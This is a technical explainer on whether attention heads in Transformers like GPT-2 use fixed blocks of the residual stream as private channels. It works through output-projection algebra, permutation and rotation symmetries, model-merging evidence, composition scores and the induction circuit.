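# Whether attention heads keep separate channels in a Transformer's residual stream

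## The question and the parts of a Transformer it concerns

A Transformer is a type of neural network that takes a sequence of text fragments and computes a prediction, which in most language models is the next fragment. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and today's large language models descend from that design. The network keeps a long list of numbers for each fragment, and each layer in turn updates these lists. Attention heads, small units that run side by side in every layer, do part of the updating by copying information from one fragment to another.

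The question is whether attention heads keep to separate parts of the residual stream's list of numbers. In the simplest version, channel-wise flow, the third head of every layer reads from and writes to the third block of numbers, so information placed there in layer 2 is still there in layer 9. A Transformer's weights could in principle work this way, and a coincidence in its dimensions makes the idea look natural.

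### From text to head slices

GPT-2 small, the smallest of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 language models, is a convenient example because much of the published evidence comes from it. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 50,257. For each token, the model looks up 768 numbers and adds another 768 that encode the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector of 768 coordinates that the model keeps for each token and to which every layer adds its output. According to the configuration in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), the model has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer, 64 numbers per head and 3,072 hidden units in each feed-forward network.

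Every layer makes two additions to the stream, and the attention heads supply the first. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors of 64 numbers each: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head takes the dot product of the token's query with its own key and the key of each earlier token. It divides these scores by 8 (the square root of 64) and applies the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. It then averages the value vectors using those weights. Queries and keys therefore determine which tokens the head copies from, and values determine what it copies. The resulting 64 numbers per token are called the head slice.

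All 12 heads do this at once. The model joins their slices in a fixed order into one row, then multiplies that row by another learned matrix, the output projection (W_O), to get the update to the residual stream.

The second addition comes from a feed-forward network, also called an MLP. It processes each token separately and computes W₂·g(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. W₁ expands the 768 coordinates to 3,072 hidden units, g is a non-linear function that damps negative values, and W₂ brings the result back to 768. Each hidden unit can read from and write to every coordinate, so the network can carry content from any block of the stream to any other.

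Before both steps, GPT-2 applies layer normalisation to the component's input vector. It subtracts the mean of the 768 coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, point out that statistics over all dimensions mix information between heads. The mixing is limited, since only the mean and standard deviation connect one block with another at this step, but it means that no block in a standard Transformer is completely isolated, whatever the other weights are. The original Transformer normalised the stream itself after each addition, whereas GPT-2 normalises only the copy that goes into a component and passes the stream to the next layer unscaled.

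The stream at any depth is therefore an exact sum. After the last layer of GPT-2 small, its terms are the token embedding, the position embedding, 144 head outputs, 12 feed-forward outputs and constant biases.

### Why the numbers suggest private blocks

The residual stream is 768 numbers wide, exactly enough for twelve slices of 64. It could therefore be divided into one block per head, with coordinates 1 to 64 for the first head, 65 to 128 for the second, and so on up to 705 to 768 for the twelfth. Entry 100 of an update is added to entry 100 of the stream, so a number in the second block stays in that block until a later component changes it. This makes the model look as if it has twelve separate lanes running through its twelve layers.

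The heads' combined width equals the stream's because of a convention for limiting computation. Vaswani and colleagues set the size of a head to the width of the model divided by the number of heads (512 / 8 = 64 in their case, the same head size as in GPT-2) so that all the heads together take about as much computation as one full-width head. Their formula works without this convention, because the output projection can map the combined slices to a stream of a different width. A designer could build a working GPT-2 with ten heads of 64 and a matrix that maps 640 numbers to 768, and there would then be no obvious reason to assign each head a block of the stream.

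Even with equal widths, the slices pass through W_O before entering the stream, and W_O can send any entry of any slice to any coordinate. For the third head to have its own channel, W_O would have to send the third slice to coordinates 129 to 192 and almost nowhere else. The query, key and value matrices of the third head in later layers would have to exclude the other 704 coordinates, and the feed-forward networks could not move content between those coordinates and the third head's 64. Training could produce such weights, but the dimensions alone are no reason to expect them.

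### What "channel" can mean

Papers on Transformers use the word "channel" for at least three different things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

Each lane described above is a fixed block of coordinates assigned to a head by its place in the order of heads. Kerce and Fox use "channelized" in roughly this sense for a model they built with such blocks. If an ordinary model had these lanes, the weights in W_O that carry the third slice should be large for coordinates 129 to 192 and close to zero elsewhere, and the third heads of later layers should take most of their input from those coordinates. Setting those coordinates to zero should harm the third heads much more than the others. No published study appears to have run this test by head position on a standard Transformer, so the case for or against has to rest on algebra and on measurements that researchers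 took for other purposes.

Engineers more often use "channel" to mean a single coordinate. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026), for example, describes GPT-2 small as having "768 embedding channels", meaning the 768 entries of the vector. The corresponding claim is that some individual coordinate, such as number 200, keeps the same role from layer to layer. If so, its values should follow a recognisable pattern at many depths, unlike values along random directions in the same space. A few coordinates, called outlier coordinates, do stand out in this way, with values far larger than the rest across many tokens and layers. We can learn little about head order from them, since every head in the model may read from the same outlier.

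Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what computations a trained network performs, usually mean subspaces when they talk about channels. A direction in the stream is a weighted mixture of coordinates, such as 0.6 times coordinate 5 minus 0.8 times coordinate 300, and a subspace is the space that a set of directions spans. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, compares the stream to a wide radio band in which each component sends and receives on its own frequencies. If channels are subspaces, then for particular pairs of heads, however the heads are numbered, the directions that the earlier head writes should overlap more than expected by chance with the directions that the later head reads. Removing those few shared directions should break the connection between that pair and leave most other connections working.

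A block of 64 coordinates is itself a subspace, so fixed blocks would be a special case of communication through subspaces. But evidence that heads communicate through a subspace is not necessarily evidence for fixed blocks. For example, a strong signal from the fourth head of layer 2 to the seventh head of layer 8 would support a shared subspace, but it would be, if anything, mild evidence against blocks because the two heads have different numbers.

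### The residual stream as a shared channel

Much of this research starts from the account in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They studied very small models, with at most two layers and no feed-forward networks. They describe each layer as "reading" from the residual stream by a linear projection, which is a multiplication by a matrix, and "writing" to it by adding the output of another linear projection. The stream does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it, so they call the whole stream a communication channel. This is yet another sense of "channel", and it doesn't imply that the stream is divided into parts.

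The product of a later layer's input weights and an earlier layer's output weights describes how much the later layer picks up of what the earlier one wrote, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. A head handles only 64 or 128 dimensions in a much wider stream, so two heads can easily write to subspaces that do not overlap. What a head writes stays in the stream until another component cancels it. The paper reports hints of such cancelling in some feed-forward neurons, whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights and so would erase the direction the neurons respond to.

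Space in the stream is scarce. In GPT-2 small, each layer computes 768 numbers per token in its heads and 3,072 in its hidden units. Over 12 layers that makes 46,080 numbers for 768 coordinates, or 60 per coordinate. Elhage and colleagues expect layers to pass far more through the stream than it has dimensions, by letting signals share directions. Fixed blocks would make this crowding harder to manage. The third heads of all 12 layers, for example, would have to deliver their output through the same 64 coordinates, even if other blocks had spare room.

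The account's most relevant claim about channel-wise flow is that the stream has no "privileged basis", meaning that nothing in the architecture favours the 768 coordinates over any other set of perpendicular axes. Suppose we rotate the 768-dimensional space by any rotation R, so that every stream vector x becomes Rx. We also replace each matrix W that writes to the stream by RW, and each matrix V that reads from it by VRᵀ, where Rᵀ undoes the rotation. A component that used to compute Vx now computes VRᵀRx, which equals Vx, so every query, key, value and prediction stays the same.

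So if a model had twelve separate lanes aligned with coordinates, rotating it could produce a model with no visible lanes and the same output on every input. Better predictions therefore cannot be the reason for lanes to align with coordinates. The rotation preserves the overlap between what one head writes and what another reads, because both sets of directions turn together, so this argument does not rule out subspace channels.

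One limit of the argument is that layer normalisation multiplies each coordinate by its own gain, which does single out coordinates. Elhage and colleagues deal with this by absorbing the gains, the shifts and the subtraction of the mean into the neighbouring matrices. This leaves only a division by one number per token, which rotation does not affect. A more serious limit is that the argument covers only what the architecture requires. Training may still produce weights that favour some coordinates, and the outlier coordinates suggest that it does.

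The account has changed little since 2021. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the residual stream as "the shared communication channel through which transformer components exchange information". They write the output of an attention layer as a sum over its heads, and the stream as the input embedding plus everything that earlier components have added. They leave normalisation out of the equations and present this as an approximation. They also contrast the stream's coordinates with those of a feed-forward network's hidden layer, where the non-linear function acts on each unit separately and so makes the individual axes meaningful. They write that no operation does this in the stream, which is the 2021 position and has the same limits. Another survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), uses the same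 additive equations but calls the stream a central "highway" that holds a shared memory state.

### Hewitt's objection

Elhage and colleagues also say that the stream has a "deeply linear structure", which the computer scientist John Hewitt disputes in his note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. He asks what the stream is linear with respect to. A late vector is the sum of all earlier contributions, each with weight one. But if an experimenter adds a vector v to the stream after layer 5, layers 6 to 10 receive different inputs and compute different contributions, so the vector at layer 10 is not simply the old one plus v, or plus some simple function of v. Hewitt attributes this mostly to the non-linear function in the feed-forward networks and to normalisation, and partly to attention, which brings in information from other tokens. He adds that a network with no residual connections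 is also "linear" in the trivial sense of being a weighted sum, with weight one on the latest layer and zero on the rest.

He also rejects the language of linear reading and writing. He argues that a function is not linear just because it begins with a matrix multiplication, and that if the matrix has full rank, it leaves out no part of the stream. Against linear writing, he argues that normalisation comes after a component's last matrix, as it does in his equations, so the component's contribution is not linear even in its hidden units. This argument does not apply to GPT-2, where normalisation comes first and the feed-forward output is a linear function of the hidden units, apart from a constant. His larger point still holds there, because the hidden units depend non-linearly on the stream.

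Hewitt does not deny that v remains in the sum, and he grants that adding vectors to the stream often changes a model's behaviour in useful ways. He wants such methods to be justified by their experimental results, not by the architecture. His argument matters most when "channel" means a subspace. A large overlap between what one head writes and what another reads shows that a route exists, but the layers in between may respond to the signal and add something that outweighs or reverses it. Wang similarly describes his map as showing the channels that the weights permit, not what passes through them on a given text. To show that a model uses a route, someone has to intervene on that route and see the output change.

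The objection does not directly apply to fixed blocks, because it does not depend on the order of heads. It does refute one careless argument for them, that whatever is in a block must keep its meaning there because layers only add to the stream. Hewitt's argument does not settle whether a single coordinate keeps its role through the layers, which has to be measured.

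## What the output projection does to concatenated heads

The first thing to settle is what the output projection does to the order in which the head slices arrive.

### Concatenation as a sum

Write z₁ for the slice of head 1, z₂ for the slice of head 2 and so on up to z_H, where H is the number of heads. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues, which treats vectors as rows, an attention layer adds this update to the stream:

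Concat(z₁, ..., z_H) W_O

In GPT-2 small, the concatenated row has 768 entries and W_O has 768 rows and 768 columns. To multiply a row by a matrix, take the first entry times the first row of the matrix, add the second entry times the second row, and continue to the end. The first 64 entries come from head 1, so they only ever multiply the first 64 rows of W_O. Call those rows W_O,1, the next 64 rows W_O,2, and so on. Grouping the 768 terms by head gives

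Concat(z₁, ..., z_H) W_O = z₁W_O,1 + z₂W_O,2 + ... + z_H W_O,H

GPT-2 also adds a constant bias, which belongs to no head. Elhage and colleagues give the same identity with vectors as columns, and explain that the concatenated form is popular because one large multiplication runs more efficiently than many small ones. The two forms are equal for any weights, so placing the slices side by side is an implementation detail that doesn't determine where each slice ends up in the residual stream.

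Each block W_O,i has 64 rows and 768 columns, so z_i W_O,i has one entry for each of the stream's 768 coordinates, and any of them can be nonzero. In *Patterns and Messages*, McCormick describes each head as producing its own full-width vector, which the code never stores because a single multiplication computes all these vectors and adds them up. Each head's output is a weighted sum of its block's 64 rows, so it always lies in a subspace of at most 64 of the 768 dimensions, which W_O determines.

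These full-width head outputs are also useful in experiments. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the language model GPT-J prompts that demonstrated a task, such as naming antonyms, and averaged each head's output over the prompts. They then summed the averages for the ten heads that most affected the answers across tasks. Adding this vector to the stream on prompts without demonstrations raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. The same could happen in a model with a separate block of the stream for each head, so the result is not evidence against such blocks.

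### Two heads with two numbers each

This example uses a layer with two heads, two numbers per head and a residual stream with four coordinates. For one token, head 1 computes (1, 2) and head 2 computes (3, −1), so the concatenated row is (1, 2 | 3, −1). The example ignores, for now, what the stream already contains.

If W_O is the identity matrix, the update is (1, 2, 3, −1). Coordinates 1 and 2 still contain the output of head 1, and coordinates 3 and 4 still contain the output of head 2. Channel-wise flow requires something close to this separation in every layer.

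Now give W_O four different rows:

| Row of W_O | Head | Entry of the slice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | 1 | 2 | (0, 2, 0, 2) |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 2 | 3 | (3, 0, −3, 0) |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 2 | −1 | (0, −1, 0, 1) |

Head 1 contributes (1, 2, 1, 2), head 2 contributes (3, −1, −3, 1), and the update is their sum, (4, 1, −2, 3). Every coordinate of the update mixes both heads. The 4 in coordinate 1, for example, is 1 from head 1 plus 3 from head 2.

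The original numbers can still be recovered. The dot product of the update with the first row of W_O is 4 − 2 = 2, and the other three rows give 4, 6 and −2. Halving these results gives 1, 2, 3 and −1. This works because the rows are perpendicular, so the components along the other three rows add nothing to the dot product with any one row. The results are halved because each row has a squared length of 2.

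A later head can recover head 1's slice with its ordinary weights. If the two columns of its value matrix are half of (1, 0, 1, 0) and half of (0, 1, 0, 1), its value vector for this token is (1, 2), which is head 1's slice with no contribution from head 2. Head 1 can therefore pass information to the later head separately from head 2, even though no coordinate of the stream is reserved for the two of them.

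Setting coordinates 1 and 2 to zero would show the difference between the two cases. With the identity matrix, this erases the output of head 1 and leaves head 2 unchanged. With the mixing matrix, it leaves (0, 0, −2, 3), and the readings for both heads change, from 1, 2, 3 and −1 to −1, 1.5, 1 and −1.5. A test that zeroes blocks of coordinates can therefore detect fixed blocks but would miss cleanly separated subspaces like those in the mixing case.

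Trained models are less tidy than this, partly because the rows of W_O need not be perpendicular. If the third row were (1, 0, 0, 0), the update would be (4, 1, 1, 3), and reading along the first row would give 2.5 instead of 1. A later head could still get the 1 from coordinate 3 alone. In general, any invertible W_O has a set of reading directions that recovers every number, but those directions can differ from the ones the heads write along.

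The other reason is that the stream already contains other signals. If coordinate 1 already contained a 5 from an earlier layer, the first and third readings would each be 2.5 too high. The stream has so little room that such overlaps are bound to occur. How well two heads can keep a signal separate from the rest has to be measured.

### Reordering the heads

If the two heads in the example swap places and keep their weights, the concatenated row becomes (3, −1 | 1, 2) and the last two rows of W_O move to the top. The multiplication gives the same four products in a different order, so the sum is again (4, 1, −2, 3). In a full model, each head's query, key and value weights must move with its rows of W_O so that the head still computes the same slice, but nothing else changes.

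Researchers who merge separately trained Transformers have to match the parts of one model to the parts of another, and they rely on the fact that the order of heads doesn't matter. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) state in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that the order is irrelevant because the layer sums the heads independently.

When W_O is the identity, the head that comes first after the swap still writes to coordinates 3 and 4, because its rows moved with it. The two heads still write to separate coordinates and the model gives the same output, but head i no longer writes to block i. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12! = 479,001,600 possible orders of its heads, and each of the 12 layers can have its own order, so the model has about 10¹⁰⁴ equivalent versions. If head i wrote only to block i in every layer of one version, only that version would satisfy channel-wise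 flow, even though all the others would make exactly the same predictions.

The boundaries between slices are meaningful before the output projection. Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, point out that one can reorder whole heads, or the entries within a head, but cannot move an entry from one head to another. Each head averages over tokens with its own attention weights, so a moved entry would get the wrong average. Within a head, one can also multiply the value weights by any invertible matrix and cancel it in W_O,i. As Theus and colleagues note, what a head copies therefore depends only on the product of its value weights and W_O,i, called its OV matrix. After the output projection, the boundaries are gone unless W_O happens to preserve them.

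### Why training does not match head numbers to blocks

Training might still favour numbered lanes for some reason other than better predictions, and a symmetry argument rules out most of the candidates.

Piven, Eitan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* that every ordering of a trained network's hidden units is equally probable if two conditions hold. First, reordering the units must leave the probability of the initial weights unchanged. Second, a training run that starts from reordered weights must end at the same weights, reordered in the same way. According to the paper, the usual ways of initialising weights satisfy the first condition, and the standard optimisers satisfy the second as long as the loss at each step and the stopping rule do not depend on the order of the units. The application to attention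 heads below is derived here from the same two conditions.

The optimisers are stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight against the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, and Adam, which also divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. Two training runs of GPT-2 could use the same data in the same order, with the second starting from the same initial weights as the first except that heads 3 and 7 of layer 2 are swapped.

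1. At the start, both models make the same predictions and have the same loss, so every weight in the second run has the same gradient as its counterpart in the first.
2. SGD moves the two counterparts by the same amount. So does Adam, because its running averages belong to individual weights and are the same for both.
3. After one step, the second model is still the first model with two heads swapped, and the same reasoning covers every later step.

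*A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves the corresponding result for reordered units under SGD and extends it to Adam, though probably not to optimisers that are themselves trained networks.

The argument also relies on the weights starting out random. When a program draws all the weights of a matrix independently from one distribution, swapping rows or columns does not change the probability of the result. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) uses the same fact in a proof about small networks. The two starting points were therefore equally likely, and so are the two finished models, which means that head 7 was as likely as head 3 to end up with any given function.

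The conclusion also covers links between layers, because the heads in each layer can be reordered independently. Suppose each head in layer 2 feeds one head in layer 8 most strongly. Head 3's partner is then equally likely to be any of the 12 heads in layer 8, so it is also numbered 3 one time in twelve. Likewise, if the 12 heads of a layer each took over one block of coordinates, head 3 would get the third block one time in twelve.

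Anyone testing whether same-numbered heads in a trained model share a channel should compare the result with the level expected by chance, not with zero. If the heads of two layers were paired one to one at random, at least one pair would have matching numbers in about 63% of models, so a single example of head 3 feeding head 3 is very weak evidence of a shared channel.

There is some indirect evidence that trained models behave as the argument predicts. Verma and Elbayad took five copies of BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words, each trained from a different random start. For each of the ten possible pairs, they mixed the two models' weights in varying proportions and measured the loss barrier, which is how far the loss of a mixture rises above the average loss of the two originals. A lower barrier means that the models' parts are better matched. The barrier was 4.13 with the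 heads matched in their original order, and it fell to 3.71 when heads with different numbers could be matched. The standard errors are 0.20 and 0.23, so the gain is modest. But the correlations they plot for one attention layer show that the most similar heads have different numbers in the two models. This supports the premise that a head's number does not determine its function. Because the comparison is between the same layer in two models, it does not test whether heads keep separate channels across the layers of one model.

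### Limits of the symmetry argument

The argument is about the distribution over training runs, so a particular model could still have a chance alignment. Piven and colleagues note that even a finite collection of trained networks need not be symmetric. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied how a single run settles on one of several circuits that could solve a task, using a simplified setting with attention-only Transformers. The random initial weights determined which circuit the model learned, with sharp boundaries between the regions of initial weights that led to each circuit. A single model can therefore have a definite arrangement that the next run would not reproduce.

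The symmetry argument is also compatible with separate channels whose order changes between layers. In every layer, each head could have its own block of the residual stream, with head 3 using the eighth block in one layer and the first block in the next. Only inspecting the weights could show whether such blocks exist.

The argument fails when the architecture treats heads differently according to their index. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) introduced one such design, ALiBi, to give a model information about word order without position embeddings. Each head subtracts a penalty from its attention scores that grows with the distance between the two tokens, and each head has its own slope for this penalty, fixed before training. Swapping two heads' learned weights therefore changes the model, because the slopes don't move with the weights.

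BLOOM, a family of open language models, uses ALiBi. Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, gives the slope of head h as 2^(−8(h+1)/H), counting heads from 0. With 16 heads, the slopes run from 0.71 for head 0 down to 0.0039 for head 15. At a distance of 500 tokens, ALiBi lowers head 0's attention score by about 354 and head 15's by about 2, so low-numbered heads are effectively confined to nearby tokens.

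Head numbering does affect the trained models. In four BLOOM models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, Schallon found that 31% to 44% of heads direct most of their attention to the first token. These heads are concentrated at numbers 9 to 15 in the models with 16 heads per layer, and roughly at 20 to 30 in those with 32. The paper's formula gives these heads the gentlest distance penalties, though the paper attributes the pattern to the "steepest" ones. It seems more likely that only heads with gentle penalties can attend to the first token from far away.

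Schallon also makes a claim close to channel-wise flow, concluding that disturbances spread preferentially between heads with the same index, on the grounds that such heads "read the same dimensional slice of the QKV projection". Schallon reset 108 heads in the 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model to random weights, retrained only those heads, and measured how much the untouched heads' attention to the first token shifted. Among untouched heads with index 15, the mean shift grew from 0.083 after three passes over the data to 0.154 after fifteen.

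This reasoning confuses the projection's input with its output. The slice is part of the output, which holds each head's queries, keys and values. The input is the whole stream, and every head can read all of it. Each figure in the table also comes from only two to four untouched heads. A rise from 0.046 to 0.070 counts as "spreading", while a rise from 0.034 to 0.051, about the same in proportion, counts as "stable". Heads with the same number also share a slope, which could make them react alike even without a common block.

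ALiBi can thus give head 15 of one layer something in common with head 15 of another. It does not tie either head to a block of the residual stream, because the slopes do not involve the stream's coordinates, and one can still reorder those coordinates freely.

### Coordinates have one numbering for the whole model

The stream's coordinates can be reordered only if every layer uses the same new order. Entry 200 of every update is added to entry 200 of the stream, so a layer with a different order would add its numbers to the wrong entries. According to Verma and Elbayad, the same permutation must be applied to the embeddings, the normalisation parameters, the output weights of every attention and feed-forward layer, and the weights that read from the stream, whereas the heads can be permuted differently in each layer.

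By symmetry, coordinate 200 is no more likely than coordinate 300 to take on a given role before training, and the same is true of heads. But once training has given coordinate 200 a role in layer 2, addition carries its value to coordinate 200 in layer 8, so a coordinate can keep one role through the whole depth of a model. No such connection exists between head 3 of layer 2 and head 3 of layer 8, so heads with the same number in different layers share a role only by chance.

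When Verma and Elbayad merged only the weights attached to the stream, leaving the coordinates in their original order gave a barrier of 4.95, while the valid reorderings they tried gave between 7.34 and 7.58. It is more plausible that these models do not correspond coordinate by coordinate, and that forcing such a match did harm, than that coordinates keep their roles from one training run to the next. By the symmetry argument, the original order should do no better on average than a random one, and they tried only reorderings computed from correlations.

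### Rotating the whole stream

The rotation that Elhage and colleagues describe is a more general change than a reordering, and the mixing matrix in the worked example is a small case of it. The matrix's rows are perpendicular and equally long, so it only rotates the axes and scales the result by √2. The update (4, 1, −2, 3) is the tidy update (1, 2, 3, −1) expressed in the new axes, with that scaling applied.

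*SliceGPT* (2024) uses such rotations to compress trained models. Its method rotates a model's residual stream, which leaves the output unchanged, and then deletes rows and columns of the model's matrices. The paper calls the property that makes this rotation possible computational invariance.

The output does change if the learned gains of normalisation stay in place. Suppose the gains are 2 for the first two coordinates and 1 for the others. We can ignore the division in normalisation because it scales all coordinates equally. The tidy stream becomes (2, 4, 3, −1), with the output of head 1 doubled. The rotated stream becomes (8, 2, −2, 3), and its four readings are 3, 2.5, 5 and −0.5, so they no longer match those of the tidy model.

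Absorbing the gains into the matrices that read the normalised vector restores the agreement. Each row of these matrices is multiplied by the gain of its coordinate, and all the gains are then set to 1. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running models at low numerical precision, makes this change before applying any rotations. Using a single gain for all coordinates, as *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) does, also avoids the problem.

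Subtracting the mean causes a similar mismatch, since the mean is 1.25 for (1, 2, 3, −1) and 1.5 for (4, 1, −2, 3). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that subtracting the mean singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Theus and colleagues write the subtraction as multiplication by I − 11ᵀ/D so that the adjacent weights can absorb it too. Here I is the identity matrix, 1 is a column of ones and D is the number of coordinates.

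They also tested whether rotations can align separately trained models. For two small GPT-2-style models with 6 layers, 8 heads and 512 coordinates, simple averaging gave a loss barrier of 4.35. Reordering the coordinates, heads and hidden units reduced it to 1.58, and allowing the stream to rotate reduced it to 0.41. For small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the corresponding barriers were 1.69, 0.45 and 0.00.

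Some of the gain from rotation may come from fitting, because a rotation has many more adjustable numbers than a reordering and Theus and colleagues tuned it on training data. But on the image models, rotation also did much better when they matched the weights without any data. If each role belonged to a single coordinate, a reordering should have been nearly enough. This is weaker evidence against blocks, because two models that rotate freely inside each block would also need a rotation to match. Checking whether the matching rotation stays within blocks of 64 coordinates would help test for them.

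The rotation symmetry belongs to the finished model and does not fully extend to training. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) observes that two Transformers that differ by a rotation keep producing the same outputs at every step of SGD, but not under Adam. (With separate gains for each coordinate, the claim for SGD would need the gains to be fixed and equal, for the reason above.)

Adam's steps depend on the coordinate system. Its first step is close to the learning rate times the sign of each gradient entry. With a learning rate of 1, a gradient of (1, 0) produces a step of (1, 0). After a 45-degree rotation, the same gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71) and produces a step of (1, 1), which is 41% longer. *Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (2026) proves that, among rotations and reflections, only those that reorder coordinates or flip their signs transform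 Adam's steps the same way as the gradients.

Adam and the gains can therefore make coordinates as a group behave differently from arbitrary directions, and Adam is one suspected cause of outlier coordinates. But neither depends on the order of the coordinates or heads, so neither connects coordinate 129 to the third head more closely than it connects coordinate 500.

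## Which heads feed which in trained models

If the symmetry argument is right, we can't use a head's number to predict which later heads it feeds. Comparisons between models are consistent with this. For example, *LEMON* (2026) compared an attention measure linked to hallucination at the same layer and head number in the language models Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and found a correlation of 0.04. But the heads within a single trained model do have definite connections, which researchers can estimate from the weights.

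### Three kinds of composition

A head reads the stream separately for its queries, keys and values, so an earlier head can influence it in three ways, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. In Q-composition, the earlier head's output changes what the later head looks for, and in K-composition it changes which tokens match, so both affect where the later head attends. V-composition affects what the later head copies. For example, if one head moves information from token 3 to token 7 and a later head moves it on to token 12, the pair works like a single head that copies from token 3 to token 12.

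The composition score estimates the strength of each connection from two matrices per head. With vectors written as columns, the QK matrix is W_QᵀW_K and the OV matrix is W_O W_V, where W_O means only the head's own part of the output projection. The score for K-composition is

‖W_QK(later) · W_OV(earlier)‖ / (‖W_QK(later)‖ · ‖W_OV(earlier)‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Q-composition uses the transpose of the later head's QK matrix, and V-composition uses its OV matrix. The score is 0 if the later head ignores everything the earlier head can write, and it cannot exceed 1.

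If the earlier head writes along a single direction and the later head reads along a single direction, the score is the cosine of the angle between them, ignoring its sign. Writing along (0.6, 0.8) and reading along (1, 0) gives 0.6. Real heads use up to 64 directions each, and Wang shows that the squared score is then a weighted average of squared cosines:

C² = Σ p_k q_l cos²θ_kl

Here q_l is the fraction of the earlier head's squared weight on its l-th output direction, p_k is the same fraction for the later head's k-th input direction, and θ_kl is the angle between the two directions.

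Composition scores can show whether heads with the same number communicate more than other pairs do. Rotating the whole residual stream leaves these scores unchanged, so they can't show whether the communication takes place in a fixed block of coordinates.

### The score expected by chance

Two unrelated heads still score slightly above 0 on average. In GPT-2 small, the squared cosines between any direction and the stream's 768 axes add up to 1, so a random direction has an average squared cosine of 1/768 with each axis. C² is a weighted average of such terms, so its expected value is also 1/768, which corresponds to a score of about 0.036. Wang proves that if one head's directions are rotated at random, the expected value is exactly 1/768, however a head's weight is spread over its directions. Elhage and colleagues correct for a similar baseline by subtracting the average score of random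 matrices of the same shapes.

Wang computed composition scores for every pair of an earlier and a later head in seven models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In untrained copies, only 2–3% of pairs scored more than two standard deviations above chance, and about as many scored that far below. In trained GPT-2 small, 55% of pairs were above chance by that standard for K-composition and 34% were below. The figures were 61% and 27% for Q-composition, and 25% and 65% for V-composition. Training evidently reduces the overlap between the directions some pairs of heads use, as well as increasing it for other pairs.

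These figures are hard to reconcile with strictly separate channels. If each head read only what one head in each earlier layer wrote, at most one pair in twelve, or 8.3%, could score above chance, and all other pairs would score 0, even if the channels changed order from layer to layer. But a few strong directions shared by all heads could raise most scores while the rest of each head's output stayed separate, so the figures are not evidence against partial separation.

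### What the score leaves out

The score depends heavily on how a head's weight is spread over its directions, so two heads that overlap completely can score far lower than two that share a single direction. If two heads write and read the same 64 directions, with equal weight on each, then 64 terms of the sum equal (1/64)² and the rest are 0, so C² is 1/64 and the score is 0.125. If two heads share only one direction, but each has 90% of its squared weight on it, their score is at least 0.9.

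One remedy is to divide by the largest norm the product could have, given the two matrices' singular values, which are the strengths with which each matrix acts along its main directions. The product reaches this maximum when the strongest output direction of one matrix lines up with the strongest input direction of the other, the second strongest with the second strongest, and so on. With this denominator, the first pair scores 1, but the second pair scores almost 1 too. The new score therefore measures how close a pair comes to its own maximum and is a poor measure of how many directions the two matrices share.

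Counting the directions that stay nonzero in the product would not help either, because nearly every pair of heads would get the same count. Two heads with learned weights are almost never exactly perpendicular in any direction, so the later head reads at least a little from all 64 directions.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) adds that the norms of the QK and OV matrices vary between layers and that common ways of simplifying the weights change the scores substantially. It proposes a measure that ignores the strength of each direction. This measure finds the closest pair of directions, one from each head's subspace, then the closest pair perpendicular to the first, and continues until it has 64 pairs. The projection kernel is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the paired directions.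 It is 64 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. According to the paper's formula, random subspaces in GPT-2 small should average 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

The two measures mostly agree across the 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. But the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, so a list of a model's strongest connections depends a good deal on the measure used. The projection kernel was better at identifying 36 heads that earlier work had tied to a particular task, with an average precision–recall score of 0.395 against 0.265 for the other measure. This comparison covers only one task, and Wang objects that the kernel discards information about how strongly a head uses each direction.

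Both measures also ignore signs, so a later head that reads a signal to erase it can score as high as one that uses it. They cover only the direct route between two heads, which leaves out any message that passes through a feed-forward network on the way.

### The induction circuit

The best-understood connection between heads is the induction circuit, which lets a model continue a sequence it has already seen. Suppose a text mentions "Mira Voss", with each name a single token, and later contains "Mira" again. The circuit predicts "Voss" as follows:

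1. At "Voss", a previous-token head in an early layer attends to "Mira" and writes into the stream of "Voss" that the token before it was "Mira".
2. At the second "Mira", an induction head in a later layer computes a query that matches tokens preceded by "Mira".
3. The key at "Voss" contains what the previous-token head wrote, so the induction head attends to "Voss".
4. The induction head copies "Voss" to the second "Mira", which makes it the likely next token.

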